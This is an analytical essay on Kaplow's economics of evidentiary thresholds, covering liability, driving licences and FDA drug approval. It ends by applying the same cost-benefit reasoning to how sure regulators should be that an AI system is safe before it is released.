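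If each harmful act did harm of 1,000 and γ were 1, the best rule would be to impose liability on every signal, which would yield a gain of 900, compared with 847 for liability on signals 2 to 4. This rule amounts to a ban, because nobody in either group would act. In a 1950 judgment that Kaplow quotes, Lord Denning reported that many great judges held the opposite view, that "in proportion as the crime is enormous, so ought the proof to be clear".

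The ban is best only because the sanction cannot rise above 100. If courts could impose a sanction of 250 on signal 4 alone, they would still deter every harmful act but would chill only one benign act in eight, and the gain would be about 949. Kaplow shows more generally that, in his main model, raising the sanction and the threshold together can keep deterrence the same while reducing chilling, because stronger evidence separates harmful acts from benign ones better. So a weak threshold for very harmful acts makes most sense when the law limits the sanction or wrongdoers could not pay a larger one.

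With 100 harmful opportunities and 1,000 benign ones, so that γ is 10, a court that applied preponderance literally would never find liability. If there is no liability, everyone acts, and signal 4, the strongest evidence, appears after 40 harmful acts and 50 benign ones. The chance that the act was harmful is then only 44 percent, so the court would give up the whole gain of 30.8. If it found liability on signal 4 anyway, it would deter some of the harmful acts, and the probability would fall further, to 34 percent. Ezra Friedman and Abraham Wickelgren, whom Kaplow cites, found a similar problem in a model of criminal juries, where crime cannot fall below a certain level if jurors insist on a minimum probability of guilt.

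When γ is 0.1, however, preponderance leads to the best rule. The weakest evidence that counts, a brief delay, then gives a 57 percent chance that the act was harmful. The match between preponderance and the best rule is a coincidence, because the preponderance condition would be the same if the harm were ten times as great.

A fixed strength of evidence does better than a fixed probability in this example. Courts that always found liability on signals 3 and 4 would lose about 17 percent of the possible gain when γ is 10 and about 6 percent when γ is 0.1. Kaplow is right that this rule is not the best in either case, but the loss is modest across a hundredfold range of γ. The loss becomes serious only in more extreme settings. If γ were 50, liability on signals 3 and 4 would do more harm than good, while liability on signal 4 alone would still bring a gain of nearly 26.

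### When a stricter threshold backfires

A stricter threshold may not reduce the number of mistaken findings of liability, because it brings back people whom the old threshold had deterred from acting, and some of them will be mistakenly found liable.

Suppose 1,000 surgeons could each gain 18 by operating on a difficult patient. If courts find liability on signals 3 and 4, the expected sanction for a careful operation is 20, so none of the surgeons operates and courts never wrongly find them liable. If courts then require signal 4, the expected sanction falls to 5. All 1,000 surgeons operate, and courts wrongly find about 50 of them liable. The stricter threshold leads to more mistaken findings, but it is still a great improvement because 1,000 worthwhile operations now take place.

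A stricter threshold can also lower the probability of guilt in cases that only just meet it. Suppose the example also includes 100 surgeons who could commit a harmful act, with benefits spread evenly between 0 and 100. Under the looser rule, everyone who operates commits a harmful act, so a surgeon who ignored an alarm is certainly guilty. Under the stricter rule, 60 surgeons commit harmful acts, and a nurse sees a mistake in 24 of those operations and in 50 of the careful ones. The probability of guilt in a marginal case therefore falls from 100 to 32 percent, even though the evidence is stronger.

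This means that a legislator who wants a higher probability of guilt might have to let courts accept weaker evidence. Kaplow adds that the probability can rise, fall and rise again as the threshold gets stricter, so a 50 percent target may correspond to several thresholds or to none. When γ was 10, for example, even signal 4 fell short.

The example works so neatly because all 1,000 careful surgeons have the same benefit. In general, a stricter threshold brings more mistaken liability when

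b_B × f_B(b_B) > 1 − F_B(b_B)

which means that many people are at the margin compared with the number who already act. If benefits were spread evenly between 0 and 100, this would require an expected sanction above 50 for benign acts, so the law would already have to be chilling more than half of them. Kaplow says only that these outcomes are plausible and that their frequency is an empirical question.

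Allen and Stein reply that mistaken convictions would not rise. If more innocent people stood trial, the prior probability of guilt would fall, convictions would become harder to get, and the usual protection would return. Their argument works only if jurors notice the change, and jurors who did would in effect be raising the evidence threshold again, whereas Kaplow's claim is about what happens at a given threshold.

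Crimes such as car theft can produce the same result in another way. The police investigate only after a theft, so innocent people are at risk only when thefts happen. If a stricter threshold cuts the chance that an investigation ends in a mistaken conviction from 4 to 3 percent, but thefts double from 100 to 200, mistaken convictions rise from 4 to 6. In Kaplow's version of the model for such crimes, deterring theft also reduces spending on investigations and the number of innocent people under suspicion.

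The same feedback complicates the argument that expensive punishment calls for stricter proof, because stricter proof can increase the number of people punished. With 100 harmful opportunities and 10 benign ones, courts would punish about 12 people if they found liability on signals 2 to 4, about 23 on signals 3 and 4, and about 24 on signal 4 alone. Rizzolli and Saraceno reached a clearer answer because they started from the threshold at which deterrence peaks, where a small change leaves the number of offenders almost the same. In Kaplow's main model, people who do nothing never face a sanction, so every reduction in the threshold increases deterrence and there is no such peak.

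Mistakes in court are therefore a poor measure of how well a law works. Kaplow imagines police who ticket parked cars at random and a court that upholds half the tickets by tossing a coin. Paying the meter doesn't change a driver's chance of being fined, so nobody pays, and every driver the court finds liable is guilty. A law that deterred nearly all wrongdoing and chilled almost no legitimate conduct would look much worse, because most of the people brought to court would be innocent.

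### Whether base rates should count

Allen and Stein object that an evidence threshold leaves out the prior probability, and that a decision-maker should use all the relevant information. In their example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, so someone with a high score on a fairly accurate test has only a 9 percent chance of having it. A doctor who looked only at the strength of the test result would treat many healthy people.

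The arithmetic is right, but treating too few high scorers does not cause people to catch the disease, whereas the number of harmful acts depends on what courts do. Kaplow had used a medical test to explain what a threshold is, and he warned that the best cutoff for treatment follows a different rule, close to the one for decisions about future conduct. He repeats in his 2013 article that prior probabilities have no central role when a rule is meant to influence behaviour beforehand. The number of opportunities still matters, through γ.

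(The two sides also define the likelihood ratio differently. Allen and Stein divide by the probability of the evidence in all cases, and Kaplow divides by its probability in benign cases. With a prior of 10 percent, evidence must have a ratio above 5 on their definition, or above 9 on his, to satisfy preponderance.)

The objection is stronger if mistaken liability is bad in itself. When γ is 10, for every 100 harmful opportunities, the best rule in the example holds about 24 guilty surgeons and 48 innocent ones liable. Many people would reject a rule under which two-thirds of those who pay are innocent, however well it deters harm. If each mistaken finding counted as an extra loss of only about $65,000, having no liability would be better.

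Kaplow answers that a special concern for innocent defendants has an ambiguous effect on the threshold, because a stricter threshold can bring more of them to court. That is true in general, but it does not answer the objection here, because abolishing liability would remove all the mistakes. Base rates therefore matter to anyone who cares how many innocent people pay, a concern that Kaplow's basic model leaves out of its measure of welfare.

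### Whether the law already weighs harm and benefit

Allen and Stein also object that Kaplow treats the burden of proof separately from the substantive law. Criminal law prohibits acts that usually do serious harm and have no social benefit. Most crimes also require that the defendant knew or suspected the relevant facts, which protects people who act innocently on the information they have. Negligence law takes account of the likelihood of an accident, the harm it would do and the precautions available. Allen and Stein argue that if these rules already separate good conduct from bad, the standard of proof should only help courts apply them accurately, and that preponderance does this best in civil cases.

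But in the surgical example, the law already draws the line in the right place. Every harmful act there does at least as much harm as good, and no benign act harms anyone. The best threshold still varies, because courts cannot always tell which side of the line an act was on, and the loss from their mistakes depends on how many people each kind of mistake affects. A better definition of negligence can reduce this problem if it leaves fewer innocent acts that resemble guilty ones, but it cannot remove it.

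The argument is more persuasive for contracts. Businesses that expect a dispute can agree in advance on what evidence will settle it, so the standard the law supplies matters less to them. Allen and Stein also point out, following the economist Gary Becker, that criminal law can make up for strict proof with heavier punishment. This fits Kaplow's own result that raising the sanction and the threshold together reduces chilling.

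Courts already adjust proof to the type of case. Allen and Stein mention *res ipsa loquitur*, which lets a court presume negligence from certain kinds of accident. Kaplow mentions predatory pricing, where American courts demand strong proof largely because they believe most such suits challenge legitimate price cuts. These adjustments show that courts consider consequences more than Kaplow's account of preponderance suggests, but they also support his claim that one threshold does not suit every case.

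Jurors may make adjustments of their own. Kaplow cites a study by Shari Diamond and Neil Vidmar, who used videotapes of real civil juries. They found that jurors often discussed plaintiffs' insurance and legal fees, although the law forbids it, to work out what award would properly compensate the plaintiff. So jurors think about consequences, but the study is not evidence that they think about deterrence or chilling.

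### What a court would have to know

To find the best threshold, a court or legislature would have to know how many people are close to committing each kind of act, what they would gain, and how the evidence differs between harmful and benign acts. Allen and Stein say that the cost of learning this would be "essentially, infinite". Even trespass covers taking a walk, parking as a couple in a secluded spot, dumping clean soil and dumping toxic waste, each with a different mix of harm and benefit. People would also change their behaviour to exploit whatever thresholds the law set, so the figures would soon be out of date. If judges made the trade-offs case by case instead, nobody could predict the result, and the uncertainty would discourage useful activity.

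Kaplow's main answer is that a literal preponderance rule needs nearly the same information. To apply it, a judge must combine the evidence with a rough idea of how common wrongdoing is, which itself depends on the threshold.

In the surgical example, with 100 opportunities for each kind of act, 60 harmful acts and 95 benign ones take place if courts find liability only on signal 4. An ignored alarm turns up in 18 of the harmful cases and about 14 of the benign ones, so the probability of harm in ignored-alarm cases is 56 percent, and preponderance requires liability for them too. Once courts impose it, only 30 harmful acts and 80 benign ones take place. An ignored alarm then turns up in 9 harmful cases and 12 benign ones, so the probability falls to 43 percent and preponderance no longer allows liability. The probability settles at exactly 50 percent only if courts find liability in about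 56 percent of ignored-alarm cases.

Working that out in advance requires knowing how the private benefits are distributed in both groups. Finding the best threshold requires the same knowledge, plus the size of the harm, which civil courts already measure when they set damages. Kaplow concludes that the information needed is essentially the same and that only its use differs.

This is correct for someone designing a rule from scratch but less convincing for a judge applying an existing one. The judge could estimate the current mix of cases by having experts review a sample of operations, without knowing how surgeons would react to a different rule. Kaplow concedes in a footnote that where courts already use a threshold that satisfies preponderance, the observed mix of cases might be enough to confirm that it does. But finding the best threshold always requires an estimate of how behaviour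 would change, which counting the acts people commit now does not provide.

Allen and Stein similarly reply that a Bayesian court would need only the evidence in the case and the shares of justified and unjustified suits. They add that real courts do not need even those shares, because jurors compare the two sides' stories. That may be true, but it supports comparing stories rather than a 50 percent rule.

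The practical objection therefore holds, though in a weaker form than the claim that the cost would be "infinite". Nobody could calculate a separate threshold for every kind of trespass, and trying to would invite the gaming that Allen and Stein describe. But Kaplow presents his alternative formulations as thought experiments, not proposals for reform, and he says that the evidence needed for sensible recommendations is not readily available.

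A legislature can also use the theory without precise figures. In the surgical example, liability on signals 3 and 4 remains the best of the four rules for any γ between about 0.4 and 7, so a rough estimate of γ would be enough. Lawmakers can tell that the threshold should be low for a class of cases in which the harm is grave, few innocent acts look similar and the sanction cannot be raised, and high where the harm is slight and many useful acts look suspicious. Between those extremes, they would have little basis for raising or lowering it.

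## The threshold for permitting future conduct

When a court fines a surgeon, the operation is already over, so the fine can do good only if other surgeons take more care because they expect such fines. A board that decides whether the surgeon may practise can directly prevent future operations by refusing permission. Kaplow puts many official decisions in the same category as the board's, including licences for drivers, restaurants and nuclear power plants, zoning permits, approvals of drugs and large mergers, and court injunctions.

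Whether to permit future conduct depends directly on whether it is harmful, and officials have to use base rates to judge that. Courts that ignore how rarely surgeons are careless can deter more carelessness, because surgeons respond to how courts decide. But when officials only permit or refuse, their decisions don't change the number of dangerous applicants, so ignoring that number just makes the decisions worse. Kaplow warns that many lawyers' unease about base rates would do real damage here.

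### Deriving the rule

In Kaplow's notation, Gain is the net harm avoided by blocking a harmful act, meaning the harm minus whatever benefit the act would have brought. Loss is the benefit lost by blocking a benign one. Given the evidence e, an official should prohibit the act when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

P(H | e) × Gain > P(B | e) × Loss

Dividing both sides by P(B | e) × Gain, and using Bayes' rule to replace the posterior odds with the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, gives

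LR(e) > [P(B) / P(H)] × [Loss / Gain]

The first fraction is the number of benign cases for each harmful one. The second is what society loses by blocking a benign act divided by what it gains by blocking a harmful one. If the loss and gain are equal, the second fraction is one and the rule is the same as preponderance. In general, the official should prohibit the act when the probability of harm is above Loss / (Loss + Gain), which is the error-cost formula with the actual consequences filled in.

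The probability of harm needed to justify blocking an activity can be almost anything. In Kaplow's example, officials initially think an activity is 80 percent likely to be harmful, and the loss from blocking a benign activity is 100 times the gain from blocking a harmful one. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the probability of harm to about 98 percent, but officials should still allow the activity. If the ratio of loss to gain is reversed, a small chance of harm is enough to justify blocking it. Kaplow therefore thinks it may be right to refuse a nuclear plant a licence even when a disaster is unlikely.

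Loss and Gain are both averages over applicants with the same evidence, because a refusal stops the driver whose job depends on a licence as well as the one who would hardly use it. For deterrence and chilling, by contrast, only the benefit to people at the margin counted.

### Two driving licences

Kaplow observes that an examiner should be much surer that an applicant is safe before granting a licence to carry hazardous substances than before granting an ordinary one. Suppose 1,000 people take a driving test, and 100 of them would be unsafe drivers. A licence is worth $10,000 to each person. An unsafe driver with an ordinary licence does $40,000 of harm on average, so refusing one produces a net gain of $30,000. With hazardous cargo, the average harm is $210,000 and the net gain from refusal is $200,000.

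| Test result | Unsafe applicants | Safe applicants | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being unsafe | Net gain from refusing, ordinary licence | Net gain from refusing, hazardous cargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious mistake | 40 | 18 | 20 | 69% | $1,020,000 | $7,820,000 |
| Several mistakes | 35 | 90 | 3.5 | 28% | $150,000 | $6,100,000 |
| Minor mistakes | 20 | 252 | 0.71 | 7% | −$1,920,000 | $1,480,000 |
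| No mistakes | 5 | 540 | 0.08 | 1% | −$5,250,000 | −$4,400,000 |

There are nine safe applicants for each unsafe one, so preponderance requires a likelihood ratio above 9. Under that standard, the examiner would refuse only people who made a serious mistake. The right threshold for an ordinary licence is 9 × 10/30 = 3, so the examiner should also refuse people who made several mistakes. For hazardous cargo, the threshold is 9 × 10/200 = 0.45, so the examiner should refuse everyone who made even a minor mistake, although 93 percent of people with only minor mistakes are safe.

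The threshold depends just as much on the base rate of unsafe applicants. If half were unsafe, the threshold for an ordinary licence would fall to one-third, and minor mistakes would be enough to refuse that licence too.

Kaplow presumes that regulators already weigh harm and benefit in roughly this way, though he doesn't survey their practice. Courts do so when deciding on injunctions. In *eBay v. MercExchange*, a 2006 patent case that he quotes, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff seeking a permanent injunction must show, among other things, that the balance of hardships between the two sides favours an injunction. Kaplow finds it odd that courts openly consider consequences for injunctions, where a rule based on probability alone would be partly right, but use such a rule in ordinary lawsuits, where he thinks it has almost nothing to do with the best threshold.

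The rule also assumes that people comply when they are refused permission. A utility cannot secretly run a nuclear plant, but people do drive without a licence. The authorities then have to catch and punish them, so deterrence and chilling matter again.

### Drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refuses approval unless a company shows that its drug works. It should approve the drug when the likelihood ratio in favour of the drug working exceeds the ratio of ineffective to effective drugs, multiplied by the ratio of the harm from a mistaken approval to the harm from a mistaken refusal.

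Regulators usually express the threshold as a significance level, the chance that a drug with no effect would pass the trial. The conventional level is 2.5 percent for a test that looks only for a benefit. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated what the level should be for drugs that treat 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States. They assumed that a drug either has a fixed, modest benefit or has no benefit and harmful side effects, and that the two possibilities are equally likely.

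They took both costs from a study of the burden of disease in the United States in 2010, which rates loss of health from 0 (none) to 1 (death). The cost of a mistaken approval is 0.07 per patient for every drug, the average severity of the adverse effects of medical treatment. The cost of a mistaken refusal is the severity of the disease itself:

(deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + number of people with the disease)

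The model also counts the harm to trial patients who take a useless and harmful drug, and the harm to everyone else when a larger trial delays an effective one. It then optimizes the trial's size and significance level together. The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives the probability of effectiveness at which approval and refusal are equally good under the model, which is 0.07 / (0.07 + severity).

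| Disease | Severity | Best significance level | Minimum chance that the drug works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 13% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 21% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 37% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 58% |

The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

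The extreme-looking result for pancreatic cancer follows from the harm the model assigns to each kind of mistake. Suppose companies test 100 effective drugs and 100 ineffective ones, in trials of the size the model recommends (1,027 patients in each group). At the 2.5 percent level, the regulator would approve 2 or 3 of the ineffective drugs and refuse about 19 of the effective ones. At 27.9 percent, it would approve about 28 ineffective drugs and refuse only 1 effective one. The higher level therefore adds about 25 mistaken approvals but prevents about 18 mistaken refusals, each of which the model treats as ten times as bad as a mistaken approval.

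### Are the costs right?

Montazerhodjat and Lo probably overestimate the harm of mistakenly refusing an effective drug. They count the whole burden of the disease as that harm, as if the drug would have cured everyone, although they assume only a modest benefit when they design the trial. If an effective drug would remove only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the optimal significance level in a trial of the same size would be about 8 percent instead of 27.9 percent.

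The cost of a mistaken approval is also a rough estimate. The same figure, 0.07, can't be right for both a mild pill and a toxic chemotherapy, and it leaves out the money patients and insurers spend on drugs that don't work. Montazerhodjat and Lo say that results from earlier trials could give a more precise figure for each drug. Tripling 0.07 would lower the best level for pancreatic cancer to about 16 percent, again holding trial size fixed. The figure of 27.9 percent therefore deserves little weight, though plausible changes to the costs still leave the level for this disease well above 2.5 percent.

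The best level also depends on the assumption of even prior odds. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that if the chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works were 60 percent instead of 50, the best level would rise to 51.2 percent. The regulator would then approve a drug even if the patients who took it did very slightly worse than those who didn't. Most of this increase comes from the smaller trial that would then be optimal. With the original trial size, the level would rise only to about 33 percent. If just one candidate in ten worked, it would fall to about 9 percent. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* (2024) shows similar variation in another model of trials. The best level was 23 percent under one assumption about the likely effects of treatments and close to 5 percent under a more pessimistic one.

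It is also unclear whether 2.5 percent is the FDA's real standard. The agency typically expects two successful trials, as *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) points out, and a drug with no effect would pass both only about once in 1,600 attempts. This makes the usual standard look even stricter for pancreatic cancer and casts doubt on the claim that the FDA is too lenient about prostate cancer. But the agency also has discretion to accept a higher risk of failure for seriously ill patients who have run out of treatments, according to UCLA Anderson Review, a business school magazine. However, the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) reports that the FDA's guidance on Bayesian trials still lists calibration to the rate of mistaken approvals as its first approach to design.

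The FDA may have reasons of its own to be strict. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from an American free-market organisation, welcomes the study and argues that mistaken approvals hurt the agency more than mistaken rejections, because newspapers can find the victims of a bad drug but nobody can identify the patients whom an unapproved drug would have saved. If that is right, the thresholds the FDA has chosen are poor evidence of how much harm each mistake does to society.

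### When a refusal shapes what people develop

The discussion so far has taken applications as given. In practice, people often invest before they apply, and the standard affects whether they invest. Developers prepare projects that need zoning permission, students train for a medical licence, and firms look for merger partners and arrange financing. Kaplow calls these mixed cases, a category that also includes punishments that restrict people afterwards, such as prison or the loss of a licence for drunk driving. The best threshold in a mixed case balances the harm prevented by deterring and blocking harmful acts against the benefit lost by chilling and blocking benign ones.

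Even the driving test is partly a mixed case. Learners practise to pass it, so Demougin and Fluet's argument against using base rates still applies to some extent.

An easier test for approving drugs may attract worse candidates. In an example from Bates and colleagues, a trial costs $10 million, and the regulator approves 5 percent of ineffective drugs and 80 percent of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose $5 million by testing it, so only effective drugs reach the regulator. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to make $40 million. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56 percent of approved drugs would then be ineffective, although the test's error rates have not changed.

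To deter companies from testing drugs they know are useless, regulators have to set the significance level below the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, puts this ratio at around 15 percent for an average late-stage trial. Bates and colleagues are more cautious, because a company that wanted to bluff would choose a cheap trial and a large market. If trials cost $50 million, testing a useless drug would be profitable under the two-trial standard only if approval were worth more than $80 billion. If one success in two trials were enough, approval would have to be worth only about $1 billion. They criticize Isakov and colleagues for recommending levels of up to 30 percent without accounting for this incentive.

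The objection is sound, but how much it matters is uncertain. At 27.9 percent and $50 million a trial, bluffing would pay once approval was worth about $180 million. But the pancreatic cancer trial in the model has more than 2,000 patients. At roughly $130,000 a patient, close to the figure in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025), it would cost about $270 million, and bluffing would pay only if approval was worth more than about $1 billion. Bates and colleagues also assume that companies know whether their drugs work, which they seldom do, and leave out lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation. Still, companies have plenty of abandoned candidates to try, and if they put many of these back into trials, the share of effective drugs would fall well below the one-half assumed in the recommendation.

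A strict standard has the opposite problem, because companies may not test effective drugs that would earn little. Hossain and colleagues let companies choose the size of their trials and look for the significance level at which a company would break even on a drug exactly as good as existing treatment. At any stricter level, no company with a worse drug applies, so being stricter prevents no mistaken approvals and only keeps out useful drugs. They find that 5 percent is about right for a drug with typical revenue, but the break-even level is between 10 and 20 percent for a cancer drug that would earn around $5 billion. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) likewise suggests that the FDA might relax the level for less lucrative drugs.

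A regulator could easily miss this because untested drugs leave no record. Relaxing the standard can even raise the failure rate among the effective drugs that companies submit, because companies start submitting drugs that are only slightly better than existing treatment, and these often fail their trials. Someone who looked only at the applications might conclude that the change had made things worse.

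The best standard for approving a drug therefore depends on both its likely profits and the severity of the disease, and the two can conflict. A very profitable drug for a deadly cancer should face a loose standard if the supply of candidates is fixed, but a stricter one if high profits would attract useless candidates. Regulators can ease the conflict by using what a company's application reveals. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) points out that a company's willingness to pay for a trial indicates how promising it thinks the drug is. With a suitable standard, the regulator can use this information to limit the chance that an approved drug is useless.

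Approval can also be partial. Bates and colleagues propose a licence that caps a company's profit from the drug, with a higher cap for stronger evidence. The regulator would set the caps so that a useless drug would on average earn no more than the cost of its trial. A company would then not expect to profit from testing a drug it knew was useless, however large the market, so the regulator would not need to know the market's size. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026), the regulator instead decides how widely a company may market the treatment. That may be easier to implement in the United States, where the FDA does not regulate drug companies' prices or profits.

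## What bar catastrophic harm implies for AI safety claims

Releasing an AI system is a permission decision, like approving a drug or licensing a nuclear plant. The developer makes a safety claim that the system will not cause a specified kind of harm when people use it in a specified way. Whoever decides, whether an official or the developer's own board, can mistakenly approve an unsafe system or mistakenly refuse a safe one.

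Liability after the fact cannot replace this decision when the possible harm is a catastrophe. Suppose a company with assets of $500 billion expects to earn $10 billion from a release that has a 1 percent chance of doing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, a hundred times the profit. But the company can lose at most $500 billion in court, so its expected liability is only $5 billion and the release looks worthwhile. Changing the standard of proof would not help, because even a court that found the company liable on any evidence could not collect more than the company has, and there would be no court if the catastrophe killed everyone. Liability can still deter harms that a developer could pay for.

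### Deriving the bar

Let q be the probability, given the evidence, that the system is unsafe. Let B be the loss from refusing a safe system, and L the net loss from approving an unsafe one, meaning the harm minus any benefit the system would have brought. Approval has an expected loss of q × L and refusal one of (1 − q) × B, so approval is better when

q < B / (B + L)

This is Kaplow's general rule for future conduct, applied to AI, and only the ratio L/B matters. To give the ratios some meaning, the last column of the table assumes that B is $10 billion and that L consists entirely of deaths, valued at $10 million each. American policymakers use roughly that figure, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

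| L/B | Approve only if the chance that the system is unsafe is below | Chance of safety required | Deaths that would give this ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 90.9% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 99.9999% | 1 billion |

Preponderance is the right standard only in the first row. Proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which American judges put at 90 percent on average, is enough only for ratios up to 9.

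The required strength of evidence also depends on the base rate. At a ratio of 1,000 and with even prior odds, the evidence must be more than 1,000 times as probable if the system is safe as if it is unsafe. If 99 in 100 comparable systems are safe, a likelihood ratio of just over 10 is enough. (Whether any available evidence is that strong is a separate question.)

When L is much larger than B, the bar is roughly B/L, so a tenfold error in estimating either one moves the bar tenfold. Nobody can estimate the loss from an AI catastrophe to much better than a factor of ten. Still, a rough estimate is enough to rule out a 50 percent standard for a system that might kill a million people.

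### Who has to prove what

Requiring a developer to prove safety to 99.9 percent sets the same threshold as requiring a regulator to show only a 0.1 percent chance of danger, because a system that is 99.9 percent likely to be safe has a 0.1 percent chance of being unsafe. The first wording sounds very hard on developers and the second very easy on regulators.

If the standard stayed at 99.9 percent but the burden of persuasion moved to the regulator, the regulator would have to be almost certain of disaster before refusing. The table shows how much the two assignments of the burden differ.

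| Standard of proof | If the developer must prove safety, refuse when the chance of danger is above | If the regulator must prove danger, refuse when it is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 25% | 75% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

If the standard of proof is 99.9 percent, the party with the burden of persuasion loses whenever the chance of danger is between 0.1 and 99.9 percent, which could easily be every disputed case. A law that borrowed the ordinary civil rule and made the regulator prove danger would let through a system with a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

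The two descriptions in the first paragraph can still differ in practice if they also imply different burdens of production. Suppose nobody has tested the system. The developer then loses if it must produce evidence of safety, and the regulator loses if it must produce evidence of even a 0.1 percent danger. The developer has the system and any test results, so the case for making it produce the evidence is at least as good as it was for the hospital with the operating-room log. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours this arrangement under the name "affirmative safety".

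### When refusal only means delay

The derivation assumes that a refusal is permanent. A developer can usually do more work and apply again, so a refusal may forfeit only part of B. If the delay forfeits a tenth of B and L/B is 1,000, the bar falls from 0.1 to 0.01 percent. The proportional fall is a little smaller at lower ratios. If L/B is 10, the bar falls from 9.1 to about 1 percent.

But a delay prevents harm only if someone uses it to find the danger or remove it. If the developer releases the same unsafe system a year later, the catastrophe merely comes a year later. Let d be the share of B that the delay costs, and c the share of unsafe systems that the developer or the regulator would catch or repair in the meantime. Releasing now is better than waiting if

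q < dB / (dB + cL)

If d = 0.1 and c = 1, this gives the bar of 0.01 percent. If the delay would catch only a tenth of unsafe systems (c = 0.1), the bar returns to 0.1 percent.

So a system can pass the original test and still be worth delaying. Suppose L/B is 1,000 and officials put the chance of danger at 0.05 percent. Approving the system is better than refusing it forever, but waiting is better still if the delay would catch more than about a fifth of unsafe systems. The option value of waiting is higher when harm is irreversible, because an official who refuses this year can approve next year but cannot undo a catastrophe. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) cites a result by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that slower adoption of a transformative technology can be best when its harms are partly irreversible.

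The case against delay is that it may last a long time and achieve little. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including a brief moratorium becoming a permanent ban. If there were a one in ten chance of that, the expected loss from the delay in the example would rise from 0.10B to 0.19B, and the bar would nearly double. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after a deployable system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. A pause before that point would catch fewer problems. Both objections support timing a delay well and setting conditions for ending it, but they do little to support releasing a finished system without a delay.

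### When rivals would release a similar system

Developers often argue that if they hold back, someone else will go ahead. If L/B is 1,000 and refusing would avert only a tenth of L, because a rival's system would probably cause the same harm, the bar loosens from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent.

However, a rival that supplies the danger will usually supply most of the benefits too. If refusal averts only a tenth of the harm but also forgoes only a tenth of the benefit, the two effects cancel and the bar is 0.1 percent again. The refused company loses its profits, but most of those go to the rival. The argument works only if the rival's system is about as dangerous but much less valuable to the public. A government might well believe this if the rival is a hostile state.

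The argument is also stronger if the rival is less careful. Suppose a developer's system has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If officials refuse it, there is a 50 percent chance that a rival releases a system with a 2 percent chance of causing one. The overall risk is 1 percent either way, so refusal forgoes the system's benefits without reducing the risk. If the rival's system were any more dangerous, refusal would increase the risk. But this assumes that the rival releases nothing if the first developer goes ahead, and AI companies tend to respond to a competitor's release with one of their own.

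A regulator with authority over all the rivals should not discount L at all. Suppose ten developers' systems may share the same flaw. Restraint by any one developer would avert almost none of the loss, but refusing all ten would avert all of it. How much of L to count therefore depends on how many developers the decision binds, which is a good reason for common rules. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) warn in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies' thresholds now differ substantially and that a lack of common minimums could create a race to the bottom.

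A related habit is to judge a system by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what already exists. European transport regulation similarly requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. But AI developers choose different baselines, including their own previous models and their competitors' models, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that total risk can then rise unnoticed. If each release may be 10 percent riskier than the one before, ten releases can multiply the risk by about 2.6, even though each increase looks small.

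### When refusal costs lives

The public debate is about much larger probabilities than 0.1 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading AI researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes far higher. Someone who believes the 10 percent estimate can favour going ahead only if L/B is below 9, and at 20 percent only if it is below 4. Giving up advanced AI would therefore have to be more than a ninth as bad as the catastrophe in the first case, and more than a quarter as bad in the second. That sounds absurd for a new chatbot, but less so for a technology that might cure most diseases.

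In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones works out when a society should accept a one-time risk of extinction in return for what AI might bring. Let U0 be total welfare without the technology and Uai total welfare if it succeeds, and set welfare after extinction at zero. Going ahead is better if the risk is below

1 − U0 / Uai

This is B/(B + L) again, because a mistaken refusal loses Uai − U0 and a mistaken approval loses U0. Jones assumes that without AI, consumption would grow by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people would die each year. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is near 1, each doubling of consumption adds about the same amount to well-being, but when γ is 2 or 3, well-being cannot exceed a fixed limit, however much people consume.

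| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, unless well-being keeps rising with consumption. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because they are the same kind of good that extinction takes away.

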